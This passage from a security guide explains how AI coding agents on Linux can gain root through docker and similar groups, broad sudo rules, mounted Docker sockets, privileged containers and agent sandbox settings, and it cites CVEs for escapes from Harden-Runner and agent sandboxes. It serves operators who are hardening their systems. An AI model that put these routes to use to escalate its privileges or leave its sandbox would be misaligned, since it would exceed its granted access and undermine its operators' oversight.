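Most of the groups that `id` prints don't give control of the machine. The `kvm` group gives access to `/dev/kvm`, the device for the processor's virtual machine support, but not to the libvirt daemon. Fedora 12 opened that device to every user so that more people could run virtual machines without a root daemon. Debian's `plugdev` group lets users mount removable drives. Files on a drive could give a user root access if they kept their special permissions, so the program that mounts the drive always disables those permissions. Hess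 and colleagues ask anyone who writes software that relies on the group to do the same.

Members of `adm` can read many of the system's logs. This isn't root access, but logs sometimes contain passwords or access tokens that programs printed by accident. Hess and colleagues leave an open note suggesting that Debian's policy should guarantee that the group allows only reading logs.

### Harden-Runner and the forgotten group

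In April 2025, a security product called Harden-Runner turned out to have closed one route to root access but left another open. Made by StepSecurity, it protects runners, the machines on which GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, builds and tests software. Runners execute a lot of code from outside the project, so an attacker who slips malicious code into a dependency can get it to run there. Harden-Runner monitors what the runner does and controls its network access. More than 6,000 open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and Google, had adopted the free version, according to *Evolving Harden-Runner’s disable-sudo Policy for Improved Runner Security* (Sharma, 2025).

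Harden-Runner's `disable-sudo` option was meant to keep build jobs from becoming root by removing the build user from the sudo policy. But it left that user in the docker group. Two researchers, who go by loresuso and darryk10, reported that a job could still reach root through the Docker daemon and could then restore the original sudo policy.

The flaw became CVE-2025-32955 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2025-32955 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of it, lists the affected versions as 0.12.0 up to but not including 2.12.0. It classes the weakness as "privilege chaining", which fits, since each component worked as intended. The problem affected runners that GitHub hosts and temporary virtual machines that users host themselves, if the option was on and the build user had access to Docker. It did not affect Harden-Runner's version for Kubernetes,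 a system for running containers across many machines. Neither Sharma nor the NVD says how many projects had turned the option on, so 6,000 is only an upper limit on the number of exposed free users.

The advisory rates the severity at 6.0 out of 10, or medium. OSV's *GHSA-mxr3-8whj-j74r* (2025) lists the ratings behind that score, and two of them are debatable. The first is that an attacker needs high privileges. That makes sense if membership of the docker group counts as a high privilege, but the option was meant to leave the build user without any. The second is that nothing confidential is at risk, although root can read every file on the runner. With low privileges required and a high risk to confidentiality, the standard formula gives 7.8, or high. Both scores take into account that an attacker first had to get code running on the machine, which makes the flaw less severe.

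StepSecurity fixed this in version 2.12.0 by adding an option called `disable-sudo-and-containers`. It keeps the restriction on sudo, blocks access to the Docker and containerd sockets (containerd is the lower-level service that Docker uses to run containers), and uninstalls Docker from the runner. The company also added alerts for attempts to bypass the old option, and said it would retire that option because it "does not sufficiently restrict privilege escalation on its own".

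Going by the advisory's description, a project that updated Harden-Runner but kept `disable-sudo` in its settings would have gained the alerts without removing its build user's access to Docker. Sharma recommends the new option only for jobs that don't use containers. A job that needs containers needs another arrangement, such as a daemon that doesn't run as root.

An operator who only removes an agent's account from `sudo` leaves the same gap as StepSecurity's `disable-sudo` option. StepSecurity shipped that option in a product meant to secure build machines, so the mistake is evidently not limited to careless people.

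### Documented behaviour

Docker, Canonical and libvirt could all reply that their software works as intended, and they openly warn about the control that group membership gives. Docker puts its warning directly above the instructions for joining the group, so an administrator who joins anyway can hardly claim that Docker misled them.

This argument is right about responsibility, and the Harden-Runner case supports it. The CVE names Harden-Runner rather than Docker because Harden-Runner had offered a restriction that didn't hold, while Docker had never offered one. But the argument has no bearing on what an account, or an agent using it, can do. The build user had held the same powers for years before the CVE. Likewise, Linux Containers' *[lxd/master] doc*, a change from May 2019, clarified in LXD's documentation that access to the socket meant trust with root on the host, but it didn't change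 what members of the `lxd` group could do.

The instructions for joining a group also don't always include the warning. Ubuntu's instructions for the `libvirt` group say that membership gives access to "advanced networking options", while the statement about a root shell is in libvirt's documentation, on another site. An administrator whose account was added automatically had no instructions to follow where a warning could have appeared.

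Because these grants are considered features, vulnerability scanners won't report them. Scanners compare the software versions installed on a machine with a catalogue of known flaws, and a fully updated Docker matches nothing in the catalogue even if the agent is in its group. A configuration audit like the Center for Internet Security's does cover the group, but someone still has to decide whether each member should have root, and to consider the agent as well as the person whose account it uses.

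## Sudo rules limited to particular programs

An operator who removes an agent from the `sudo` group often leaves it some root access, such as a sudo rule for the one program that needs root. The rule looks much narrower than group membership, but how narrow it is depends on what the program can do, which the policy file doesn't describe.

### How to read a rule

Debian's *sudoers(5)*, the manual for sudo's policy file, gives the structure of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". For an agent that works on an online shop, an operator might write:

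```
agent web1 = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart shop
```

This lets the account `agent`, on the machine `web1`, restart a service called `shop` as root without typing a password. (Systemctl is the program that controls the services systemd runs.)

| Part | In the example | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Who | `agent` | A name that starts with `%` is a group, so the rule covers all its members |
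| Where | `web1` | `ALL` means every machine that uses this policy |
| As whom | `(root)` | If this part is missing, sudo normally assumes root |
| Password | `NOPASSWD:` | It also applies to later commands in the same list, until `PASSWD:` reverses it |
| Program | `/usr/bin/systemctl` | A path that ends in `/` covers every file in that directory |
| Arguments | `restart shop` | If the rule gives none, the user may add any; `""` forbids them all |

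Leaving out the arguments probably causes the most trouble, because it makes the rule broader. If the example ended after `systemctl`, the agent could stop any service on the machine or change how that service starts.

When several rules match a command, sudo applies the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific. A general rule near the bottom of the policy can therefore override a carefully limited one above it.

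If a rule requires a password, sudo normally asks for the user's own, not root's. By default, it then accepts further commands in the same terminal for 15 minutes without asking again. A user with at least one passwordless (`NOPASSWD`) rule on the machine can also, by default, list all their rules without a password. Under default settings, a password prompt when listing rules therefore means that none of the account's rules is passwordless, but it doesn't show what the account may run with a password.

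All of this describes the original sudo. Recent Ubuntu releases install a rewrite called sudo-rs, which leaves out some of the options, so an operator should check the manual on the machine itself.

### Permission for a program, not for a task

Sudo decides whether a program may start. The program then runs as root, and by default sudo does not restrict what it does. An operator may write a rule so that an agent can look at the web server's settings, but the policy file specifies only a program and possibly its arguments, not the intended task. The program can also do anything else it is capable of as root.

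Four kinds of program turn a narrow-looking rule into full root access:

- A program that can start other programs, as many editors and mail readers can, starts them as root, and one of them can be a shell.
- A program that writes to files of the user's choosing can change the files that determine who is an administrator.
- A program that loads settings or add-ons from a place the user controls will carry out their instructions as root.
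- A package installer runs scripts that come inside the package, so whoever chooses the package also chooses what runs as root.

Programs that manage accounts belong with the second kind, because they edit the file that lists administrators. The Docker client is similar to the first kind. A sudo rule that lets an agent run only `docker` gives it the same control of the daemon as membership of the docker group. A program that can only read files gives less than full root access, but when run as root it can read password hashes and private keys, which may be nearly as bad.

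Sudo offers some protection against the third kind. By default it gives the program a fresh, minimal set of environment variables and sets HOME to root's home directory, so the program won't look for its settings in the agent's. One of the manual's sample policies keeps the user's own HOME, with a comment that this may lead to privilege escalation. The `SETENV` tag lets users pass in their own variables, and according to Debian's manual, only trusted users should be allowed to do this.

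A program can also take its settings from the directory it starts in. Unless the policy specifies otherwise, sudo starts the program in the user's current directory. For an agent, that is usually the project directory, where it can write. A build tool that reads its instructions from the current directory will then follow the agent's instructions as root. The agent may have edited those instructions as a legitimate part of its job.

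Sudo access is hardest to refuse for package installers. GitLab's *Workspaces ADR 016*, a design decision about online development environments, explains that developers often need sudo to install and configure the software their projects depend on. Their agents often need it too. A sudo rule that simply names the installer allows package files from any source. An operator could reasonably argue that packages in the distribution's own signed collection are safe enough, since the operator already trusts the people who wrote their scripts, but that argument doesn't cover packages from elsewhere.

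A rule can also come to grant more power without anyone editing it. According to a pseudonymous post on DEV Community, the rule stays in place through upgrades and staff changes while the program it names gains new features, all of which the rule covers. The source is weak, but the point follows from how sudo works, because a rule identifies a program by its path and an update puts the new version at the same path.

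A narrow rule still protects against some accidents. If the rule covers only an editor, `sudo` will refuse to run a mistaken deletion command, which could destroy the system under a rule that covers every command. But a narrow rule gives very little protection against an agent that is looking for a way around an obstacle.

### GTFOBins, a catalogue of such programs

An operator can find out what a program can do by looking it up in GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ordinary Unix programs that can get around local security restrictions on a misconfigured machine. *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a paper on language models and Linux privileges, credits the catalogue to Pinna and Cardaci and reports that penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, commonly search it for programs that a sudo rule allows. The project's code repository dates from May 2018, according to Ecosyste.ms,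 and the catalogue now covers several hundred programs. More than 13,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it by June 2026, according to GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* (2026).

Each GTFOBins entry has two parts that matter to an operator. The first, according to the project's contributors' guide, is a list of functions, such as opening a shell, writing a file or loading a library. These three correspond to the first three kinds of program above. An entry can also record that one program gives access to another, as when a harmless-looking tool displays its output in a pager (a program for reading text one screen at a time) that can open a shell.

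The second part is the context in which each function works: through sudo, as a set-user-ID program, with certain Linux capabilities, or with no special privileges. Some shells give up borrowed privileges when a set-user-ID program starts them. But a program run through sudo never drops the privileges it acquired, according to the catalogue's definition, which is reproduced by pwn.college, a security teaching site. A program that is fairly safe in one of these two contexts can therefore be equivalent to root in the other.

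Splunk's *Linux Living Off The Land*, guidance for people who monitor systems for intrusions, describes the behaviour in the catalogue as built into the applications and typically neither malicious nor vulnerable. Updates therefore won't remove it, just as they won't remove Docker's directory sharing.

To use the catalogue, an operator looks up each program in the agent's sudo listing and checks which functions appear under sudo. The operator doesn't need to try the examples. If the program can open a shell, run commands, write files or load libraries, and the rule leaves the arguments open, the operator should treat the agent as having root access. If the rule fixes the arguments, the entry may not apply, and the operator has to check the program's manual to find out.

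A missing entry is much weaker evidence. The catalogue covers programs that many systems share, so it doesn't include a company's own deployment script, which is the sort of program an operator writes a sudo rule for.

### Exclusions and wildcards

Some operators instead allow everything except a few dangerous programs. In sudo's policy, an exclamation mark excludes a command, so a rule could allow `ALL` but exclude the shells. Debian's manual warns that this is generally ineffective and calls such restrictions "advisory at best". Sudo recognises an excluded program by its path, so the user can run a copy with a different name. The user can also open a shell from inside another program.

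Some of the manual's own examples conflict with this warning. One lets a user run anything in `/usr/bin` except the shells and `su`, although that directory normally also holds editors and programming languages. Another lets a user run the programs that create and modify accounts, which is enough to create an administrator. The manual describes some of its examples as contrived, and they show the syntax correctly, but an operator who copies one into a real policy may be granting root access.

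Mistakes with wildcards are harder to notice. An asterisk in a rule's arguments matches any characters, including spaces and slashes, because sudo compares all the arguments as one string. The manual gives the example of a rule meant to let operators display log files whose names begin with "messages". The asterisk at the end also matches a space followed by a second file name, so operators can also display the file of password hashes.

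Since version 1.9.10, sudo has accepted regular expressions, a more exact notation for text patterns, and the manual uses one to fix the log rule by ruling out spaces. The manual strongly discourages using a regular expression to name a program in an exclusion, because the user can easily bypass the exclusion by giving the program's location in a different form. It recommends handling anything complicated in a script instead of in the policy file.

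Sometimes the operator can avoid sudo altogether. For example, if an agent only needs to read logs, the operator can often add it to the `adm` group, which doesn't give it permission to run any program as root.

### What the usual restrictions prevent

#### NOEXEC

The `NOEXEC` tag stops a program from starting any other program, so users can't open a shell from an editor or pager. On Linux, sudo does this with a filter in the kernel. The tag doesn't limit what the program itself does, and it is unsuitable for programs that need to start others. A package installer, for example, couldn't run its scripts.

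The manual's example of the `NOEXEC` tag lets a user run `vi`, a text editor, as root. The tag stops the user from opening a shell from the editor, but the user can still save to any file on the system, including the sudo policy. The manual says that blocking shells is "not a panacea" and recommends a different tool for editing.

Compliance checks can miss this. ATO Pathways' *Ensure Privileged Escalated Commands Cannot Execute Other Commands*, a high-severity hardening rule, requires the `NOEXEC` tag in the sudo policy. Read literally, it would be satisfied by a single tagged sudo rule, even if the agent's own rule had no tag. Even if every sudo rule had the tag, an agent allowed to run an editor as root could still overwrite system files.

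A related tag, `INTERCEPT`, makes sudo check its policy each time the permitted program tries to start another. It suits jobs in which a program needs to run other programs. But some programs don't work properly with it, and it can't stop a shell from reading or writing sensitive files, because a shell can do that without starting another program.

#### Sudoedit

The manual recommends sudoedit for editing files. Sudoedit makes a temporary copy of the file, opens the copy in an editor that runs as the ordinary user, and then updates the original. A shell opened from the editor therefore doesn't have root's powers.

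Whether a sudoedit rule is safe depends on the file it covers. The manual's example lets the user change the message that people see when they log in, which is harmless. The same kind of rule for a scheduled job or a service definition would let an agent decide what root runs next. The file's location also matters, because a user who can write to the directory can replace the file with a link to a different one. Sudoedit has refused to follow such links since version 1.8.15 and to edit files in user-writable directories since 1.8.16, but an administrator can turn off both protections.

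#### Fixed arguments

A rule that lists a command's arguments in full keeps the user from choosing other files or options. One of the manual's examples lets every user mount a CD-ROM without a password, but only with two options that make the system ignore set-user-ID programs and device files on the disc. Debian does much the same with removable drives.

Fixed arguments don't control what happens after the program starts. A pager opened on a fixed file, for example, still takes commands from the keyboard. Fixed arguments also don't control the files the program uses. In the online shop example, the rule only allows the agent to restart `shop`. But if the service runs as root and its code is in the project directory, any changes the agent makes to the code will run as root after a restart. This can happen without anyone intending it, because editing and restarting the shop is the agent's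 job.

`systemctl show shop -p User -p ExecStart -p FragmentPath` prints the account the service uses, the program it starts and the location of its definition. An empty `User` line normally means root. If the operator gives the service its own ordinary account, and only root can change the definition, the rule gives control of that account instead of root. The operator then has to check what that account can access.

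#### A script that only root can change

The most flexible of these restrictions is to allow only a short script that performs the task and nothing else. The sudo rule names the script and uses `""` to forbid arguments. The agent can start the task but cannot choose which programs the script runs or with what options.

A sudo rule limited to one script is safe only if the agent can't alter the script itself, any directory above it, or any file or program it uses. `namei -l /usr/local/sbin/NAME` lists the owner and permissions of each directory along the path. On an older Debian installation, it may show that the `staff` group can write to part of `/usr/local`, in which case a script there isn't safe from that group's members. The script should also call programs by their full paths so that it doesn't run a different program with the same name.

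Sudo can check a script's digest, a kind of fingerprint, and refuse to run the script if its contents have changed. The manual gives the example of a backup script in a directory that the user running it can write to. It warns that a user who can write to the script may be able to replace it after sudo checks it but before it runs, so a directory that only root can write to is the better defence. An administrator also has to update the digest after every legitimate change.

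### The firewall rule in Codex's container

OpenAI once used a rule of this kind in its agent tooling. In early 2025, a script in the Codex repository started the agent in a Docker container under an unprivileged account called `node`. A second script then set up a firewall inside the container that restricted the agent's network access but let it reach OpenAI's API. Setting up a firewall requires root, so the container included sudo and a rule that let `node` run the firewall script as root without a password.

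The rule was better than most because it named one script with one purpose, though it didn't forbid arguments. According to OpenAI's record, the developer Michael Bolin removed the rule as unnecessary on 24 April 2025, in change number 627 to the project. The change description gave no way of abusing the rule.

Bolin reasoned that Docker already lets the person who starts a container run commands inside it as root from outside, so the start-up script now sets up the firewall that way. The change deleted the sudo rule, removed sudo from the list of software to install in the container, and let only root read or run the firewall script. To test the result, Bolin asked Codex to fetch OpenAI's website, which the firewall should have blocked. The request failed, although in some runs Bolin first had to persuade Codex that it had network access and should try.

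The test confirms that the firewall still worked. More importantly, nobody has to prove the old rule safe any more. Root inside the container could have rewritten the firewall, so while the rule existed, the limit on the agent's network access depended on the script having no weakness that `node` could exploit.

That would have become harder to guarantee as the script developed. Five days later, another change added common package registries to the list of permitted sites, according to OpenAI's *Commit graph*. In a later version, OpenAI's *run in container*, the start-up script checks the format of each permitted address and stores the list in a root-owned file that nobody else can change. It then runs the firewall script from outside the container and deletes that script from the container. If the old rule had stayed, OpenAI would also have had to make sure that the agent could never run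 the firewall script with its own list.

The privilege still exists, because whoever runs the start-up script needs control of the Docker daemon. A second agent running under the same developer's account, outside the container, would have that control too.

An operator who can list the required packages in advance can also install them before the agent starts, and then doesn't have to give the agent a sudo rule for the package installer. OpenAI's Codex cloud service has a setup phase that can install dependencies over the network before the agent phase starts. Installing packages in advance works less well for open-ended jobs, in which the agent finds out halfway through that it needs something else.

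### Where sudo asks for no password

On some machines the agent's account already has full sudo rights without a password, so it doesn't need a rule for a particular program to get root access. GitHub's hosted runners work this way, according to StepSecurity's *Run your job without sudo access*, so an agent running in a build job has full root access. GitHub discards the machine afterwards, which limits lasting damage but doesn't protect the credentials on it while the job runs.

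StepSecurity's product monitors whether a job ever uses sudo and recommends disabling sudo if it doesn't. An operator can do much the same on other machines, because sudo logs both successful and failed attempts by default. On systems with systemd's log, `journalctl -t sudo` usually shows them. If the agent's account has no legitimate entries for a few weeks, that is a good reason to remove the account's sudo rules.

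Cloud images, the ready-made systems from which providers start virtual machines, also commonly give their first account passwordless sudo. The owner logs in with a cryptographic key, so the account may not have a password to ask for. This is understandable on a new server with one administrator, but the first account is also the obvious place to install an agent, which can then become root by putting `sudo` in front of a command. Images vary, but an account whose sudo listing shows `NOPASSWD: ALL` after `(ALL)` or `(root)` has full root access without a password.

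Development containers have no common default for sudo. Some images include passwordless sudo so that developers can install tools. Hosted services have tended to be stricter. Red Hat's *Run privileged commands more securely OpenShift Dev Spaces* (2025) notes that cloud environments usually don't allow tasks that need sudo, such as installing a package, because a container running as root may compromise its host, intentionally or not. GitLab used to forbid sudo in its workspaces. It later decided to allow sudo using existing isolation tools, since the Kubernetes feature that gives a container its own set of user IDs wasn't yet generally available.

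On a cloud server, `NOPASSWD: ALL` gives the agent control of the whole machine, but in a well-isolated workspace it may give the agent nothing beyond its own container, even though the sudo listing can look the same in both.

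## Sockets and container settings that expose the host

A container can protect the host from an agent with full sudo rights, but several common settings remove that protection. Most of these settings don't show up in the agent's groups or sudo rules.

### Why developers share the Docker socket

A container normally has no access to the host's Docker daemon. When a program inside needs to manage containers, developers often mount the daemon's socket into the container, much as they would share a file. For example, a build job running in a container may have to produce container images. A monitoring tool needs to know which containers are running and how much memory they use. A development container, which holds a project's tools, may have to start a database for the tests. Docker points out that agents often need to build images and run containers too.

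Some agent frameworks use the Docker socket to isolate the tools their agents run. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in containers that it starts through the local Docker socket. If the operator also runs OpenClaw's main program, the gateway, in a container, the gateway needs the host's socket to start the tool containers. A 2025 blog post, *Autonomous development using OpenHands*, describes the same dependence in another framework, OpenHands.

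Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, similarly requires users to share the host's Docker socket if they run it in a container and also want its sandbox, according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The project must also have the same path inside the container as on the host, because the host's daemon looks for it on the host's filesystem.

The path has to match because containers started through the socket don't run inside the first container. The host's daemon starts them alongside it and mounts whatever host directories the request names. The first container's limits apply to its own processes but not to the daemon. McCune, in *An Introduction to Docker Security*, shows that a Docker command run inside a container with access to the socket lists the host's containers, and describes getting from there to root on the host as relatively simple.

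An agent in such a container doesn't have to belong to the docker group to use the socket. Docker runs a container's processes as root unless the image or the start command names another user, and root can open the socket. The output of `id` is the same whether or not the socket is there. Running `grep sock /proc/self/mountinfo` in the agent's session shows most individually mounted sockets. The earlier search for writable sockets finds those inside a mounted directory, such as the host's `/run`.

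The Docker socket can pass an ownership check on the host even if containers have it mounted. Datadog's *Only the root account and Docker group members have ownership* describes a rule that the socket should belong to root and the docker group. `stat -c %U:%G /var/run/docker.sock` shows the current owners, and `chown root:docker /var/run/docker.sock` restores the default.

It also matters which container has the socket. OpenClaw's gateway may need it, but OpenClaw blocks mounting it in the sandbox containers where the agent's commands run. A careless command there can't reach the host's daemon, although a flaw in the gateway might still expose it. If a Gemini CLI user keeps the socket mount but leaves the sandbox off, the agent's commands run in the container that has the socket.

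Installing a project's dependencies can run scripts that get the same access to the daemon as the agent. Arrange Act Assert, a programming blog, warns against mounting the socket where untrusted install scripts also run. For an earlier version of its sandbox product, Docker advised sharing the socket only when the user fully trusts "the code the agent is working with". That level of trust is hard to justify for a project with hundreds of dependencies.

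### Why a read-only socket still accepts commands

People who share the Docker socket with a monitoring tool often add `:ro`, which mounts it read-only. This doesn't restrict the requests the tool can send to the Docker daemon, so the tool can still change containers as well as inspect them.

A read-only mount stops a container from deleting the socket file, renaming it or changing its permissions, but not from connecting to the socket. The kernel uses the file only to find the daemon, and requests then pass between the two processes without being written to the file. The kernel does check the socket's write permission when a program connects, but that check doesn't depend on whether the mount is read-only. Once connected, the program can ask the daemon to create or delete containers as well as list them.

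If an operator mounts a host directory such as `/run` read-only, the container can't change ordinary files there, but it can still connect to any socket that its user has permission to open.

### Other sockets and network ports

Removing the Docker socket from a container doesn't protect the host if another socket gives the same control. McCune lists containerd's socket, usually `/run/containerd/containerd.sock`, as a second way to take control of a Docker host. Containerd also runs as root. Ordinary accounts on the host normally can't open its socket because only root owns it, but root inside a container usually can if someone has mounted the socket there.

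Podman, an alternative to Docker, normally needs no daemon, and each command starts containers with the powers of the user who ran it. But Podman can also run a service that accepts Docker's requests, so that Docker tools work with it. If root runs this service, control of its socket, usually `/run/podman/podman.sock`, gives root on the host. If an ordinary user runs it, the socket is in that user's directory under `/run/user` and gives only that user's powers. Both sockets have the same filename, so the operator has to check the directory and owner to tell them apart.

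The Docker daemon can also listen on a network port. By convention it uses port 2375 without authentication and port 2376 with TLS encryption and certificates. McCune notes that anyone who can reach an unauthenticated port can probably gain root on the host. Docker states that the current daemon won't start if it is configured to listen on the network without TLS, but older installations may still have an open port. Even if a firewall blocks other machines, containers on the same host may still be able to reach the port.

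Certificates stop outsiders from connecting to a Docker daemon, but they don't necessarily stop an agent that runs as the developer. Docker's client keeps the certificates in `~/.docker` by default, and such an agent can normally read the developer's files. `docker context ls` lists the daemons that the account is set up to use, and `echo "$DOCKER_HOST"` shows whether an environment variable selects a different one. If the daemon is on another machine, the agent can gain root there instead of on its own host.

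Some sockets can give an AI agent access to other machines, but not root on the host. Docker's Sandboxes product forwards the socket of the user's SSH agent, a program unrelated to AI agents that holds login keys and signs with them. According to Docker, processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read the private keys. SSH uses signatures to prove who is logging in, so an AI agent may be able to log in to a server where the user is an administrator, if the network policy allows the connection.

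### Privileged mode, host directories and Linux capabilities

A container can expose the host without any control socket. Each of the settings below removes part of the separation that Docker normally provides.

| Setting | Boundary it removes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Most of Docker's limits on capabilities, devices and requests to the kernel | Root in the container can use the host's disks and change kernel settings |
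| Writable host directory | The separation between the container's files and the host's, for that directory | The container can change those files, as root if it runs as root |
| `SYS_ADMIN` capability | Limits on many administrative operations, including mounting filesystems | Depends on the remaining limits, but often comes close to root |
| `SYS_MODULE` capability | The ban on adding code to the kernel | The added code runs in the kernel that the host also uses |
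| Host network | The container's separate network | The container can reach services that listen only on the host's local address |
| Host process list | The container's separate view of processes | The container can see the host's processes and, as root, may be able to stop them |

The last two settings don't necessarily give root by themselves. They become more serious in combination, for example when a container on the host's network can reach an unauthenticated Docker port.

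Operators usually turn on privileged mode because something failed without it. Running a Docker daemon inside a container commonly requires it, and using some hardware can too. An agent's own sandbox may be another reason. On Linux, the Claude Code sandbox relies on a program called bubblewrap, which may fail to start in an ordinary container. Making the container privileged will probably get it working, but this removes most of the container's isolation in exchange for a sandbox that covers only shell commands. As an alternative, Anthropic offers a weaker version of the sandbox, which it recommends only when the outer container already provides enough isolation.

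The risk of giving a container a writable host directory depends on which directory it is and which user the container runs as. Sharing the project directory is normally reasonable, because the agent has to edit it. A container that runs as root and can write to the host's `/etc` can change the files that define accounts and sudo rules, which amounts to root access on the host. Docker can map root inside a container to an ordinary user on the host, but this is off by default. OpenClaw blocks sharing of `/etc`, `/proc`, `/sys` and `/dev`, and of any parent directory that would expose them. This list is a sensible start, but it doesn't cover other directories containing scripts that root runs.

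Containers can also be restricted much more tightly. An example configuration in OpenClaw's *Docker backend* drops every Linux capability, disconnects the network, and makes the container's filesystem and the agent's workspace read-only. OpenClaw also keeps programs in the container from gaining new privileges. An agent confined like this can review code, but it can't edit the project or download a package, so most programming tasks need looser settings.

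An operator can check a running container from the host with:

```
docker inspect -f '{{.HostConfig.Privileged}} {{.HostConfig.CapAdd}}
{{.HostConfig.NetworkMode}} {{.HostConfig.PidMode}} {{json .Mounts}}' NAME
```

The output shows whether the container is privileged, which capabilities someone added, and whether it uses the host's network or process list. It also shows each mount's source and whether the container can write to it.

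### Docker Desktop on macOS and Windows

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on macOS and Windows Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a Linux virtual machine. Control of the daemon then gives root in that virtual machine, not on the Mac or the Windows system. (Docker Desktop for Linux also uses a virtual machine, unlike the Docker Engine package that most Linux servers run.)

Docker Desktop still shares parts of the user's filesystem with the virtual machine so that containers can work on projects. On a Mac, these normally include the home directory. Anyone who controls the daemon can access those files with the user's own permissions. They can also delete every container in the virtual machine, along with any databases stored there.

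NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor for macOS. In versions before 3.0.0, an agent in the sandboxed mode could read and change the user's home directory and run commands on the Mac with the user's privileges, without a further permission prompt. The flaw required Docker Desktop and a tool for development containers. GitHub rated its severity 7.7 out of 10, or high.

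None of that gives root access on the Mac, which protects the other users on a shared computer. This protection matters less on a laptop with one user, because the operating system is easy to reinstall, while the home directory holds the person's work, login keys and saved credentials.

On Windows, Docker Desktop usually runs its virtual machine through WSL2, the Windows feature for running Linux. That machine can normally access Windows drives with the user's permissions, so the user's files are at risk in much the same way.

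### What coding agents' sandboxes do about sockets

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) reported in July that sandboxed agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach the Docker socket. They list the issue as fixed, but the operator's settings can give agents access to the socket again even in a corrected version, and the defaults differ between products.

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs an optional filter on requests to the kernel to block Unix sockets. If the filter is missing, the rest of the sandbox still starts, and the socket's own permissions decide whether a command can connect. Limits on writing files don't prevent the connection, for the same reason that a read-only mount doesn't. The panel that opens with `/sandbox` shows whether the filter is missing. The filter also matters under WSL2, because WSL passes requests to start Windows programs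 through a Unix socket. Without the filter, a sandboxed command may be able to start programs on the Windows side.

According to Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting*, notes from a software project that uses Claude Code, the setting for opening individual sockets works only on macOS. On Linux, the setting that lifts the filter opens every socket. A Linux operator who only wants the tests to reach Docker therefore also exposes any other daemon that the account has permission to contact.

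Anthropic describes Docker as incompatible with the sandbox. It tells users to exclude the Docker commands they need, and doesn't suggest opening the Docker socket. Excluded commands run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends a narrow pattern, such as one that covers only `docker compose`, which starts a group of containers described in a file. But as Anthropic warns, that file also specifies which host directories the containers receive, and it is usually in the project, where the agent can edit it. The narrower pattern rules out other Docker commands, but the agent can still choose what the daemon shares.

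A permission rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox, even if no exclusion covers it. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and a rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so the operator may see no prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries. Excluded commands still run outside the sandbox, and a project's own settings file can add exclusions unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory.

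Codex starts with network access off. OpenAI also provides a network proxy that, once turned on, blocks all Unix sockets except those the user lists. If the user turns on network access without the proxy, connections are unrestricted and the proxy's socket list presumably has no effect. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which describes a newer system still in beta, advises using the list "only for local integrations such as Docker". This advice could easily reassure someone who doesn't know what Docker can do. OpenAI warns more strongly about the option that allows all sockets, whose name begins with "dangerously", but the Docker socket alone is enough to give root on an ordinary Linux host.

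Google's instructions for sharing the Docker socket with Gemini CLI don't mention that doing so gives the container control of the host. Someone who follows them to improve isolation can end up with less isolation than a plain container would provide. By contrast, AkitaOnRails, the developer of a smaller tool, announced in *AI-Jail* (2026) that the sandbox would share the socket only if the user asks for it, and would show a warning.

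Operators can check whether sandboxed commands can reach a Docker daemon with `docker version`, which changes nothing. For Codex on Linux, `codex sandbox linux docker version` runs it in the sandbox. In Claude Code, the operator can ask the agent to run it and decline any offer to retry outside the sandbox. If the output has a section headed "Server", the command reached a daemon. An error doesn't prove that the sandbox blocks access, because the Docker client may be missing or set up for a different socket. The test also doesn't cover programs that the harness starts outside the sandbox, such as Claude Code's MCP servers, which give the model additional tools. An MCP server that manages containers may have full use of the socket.

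### Filtering proxies and authorization plug-ins

An operator who has to share the Docker socket may want to allow only some requests, using either a filtering proxy in front of the socket or a plug-in that the daemon calls.

A filtering proxy is a separate program that has access to the real socket, offers callers another one, and forwards only the requests allowed under its policy. This suits monitoring tools, which mostly need to list containers and read statistics. But allowing all read requests is too broad. Docker's description of a container includes its environment variables, where people often put passwords, and other read requests can copy files out of a container.

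An agent that has to start containers is much harder to accommodate. The request to create a container goes to the same address whether the container gets no host files or all of them, and only the body of the request differs. A proxy that checks only the address and the type of request must therefore allow both or neither. A useful proxy has to read the body and refuse privileged mode, added capabilities and host directories outside the project. It should also refuse any setting it doesn't recognise, since new versions of Docker add more. And it has to restrict what the agent can do with existing containers, because one of them may already have the access that the proxy refuses to new ones. Docker similarly advises that web servers that create containers on request must check the parameters carefully, so that a malicious user can't make Docker create arbitrary containers.

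Docker's daemon can send each request to an authorization plug-in and carry it out only if the plug-in approves it. `docker info -f '{{.Plugins.Authorization}}'` lists any active plug-ins. A plug-in needs the same detailed rules as a proxy, and it must refuse a request when it doesn't have enough information to evaluate it. In 2024 Docker fixed CVE-2024-41110, a flaw that could let the daemon send a plug-in a request without its body, so the plug-in might approve a request it would otherwise have refused.

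The main advantage of a plug-in is that it checks requests to the Docker daemon from both the local socket and the network, so callers can't avoid it by switching routes. A proxy protects nothing if the agent can also open the original socket, so the operator has to remove the agent's account from the docker group and make sure no container it uses has the original socket mounted. Neither a plug-in nor a proxy covers containerd's socket, which bypasses the Docker daemon.

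A proxy is better than a plug-in at treating callers differently. The operator can give the agent a restricted socket while a developer with a separate account keeps the normal one. A plug-in can identify a caller only from a network certificate, so it can't distinguish the developer's requests from the agent's when both come through the local socket. The same rules then have to restrict the agent without blocking the developer's work. McCune notes that few people have adopted these plug-ins, and this limitation may be part of the reason.

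Both measures can work well when the permitted requests are few and predictable. An agent that builds and tests whatever a project needs uses so much of Docker's interface that giving it a separate daemon is usually simpler than writing a safe policy for the host's daemon.

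## How often operators misjudge their agent's privileges

Some operators give an agent root on purpose, but others think it has only an ordinary user's privileges and so see no reason to take the precautions that root calls for. No published study seems to have measured how common this mistake is, so the available evidence is indirect.

### What a study would have to measure

Among operators who believe their agent can't become root, the misjudgement rate is the share whose agent's account has a privilege path. To measure it, a researcher needs to know both what each operator believes about a particular account and what that account can do.

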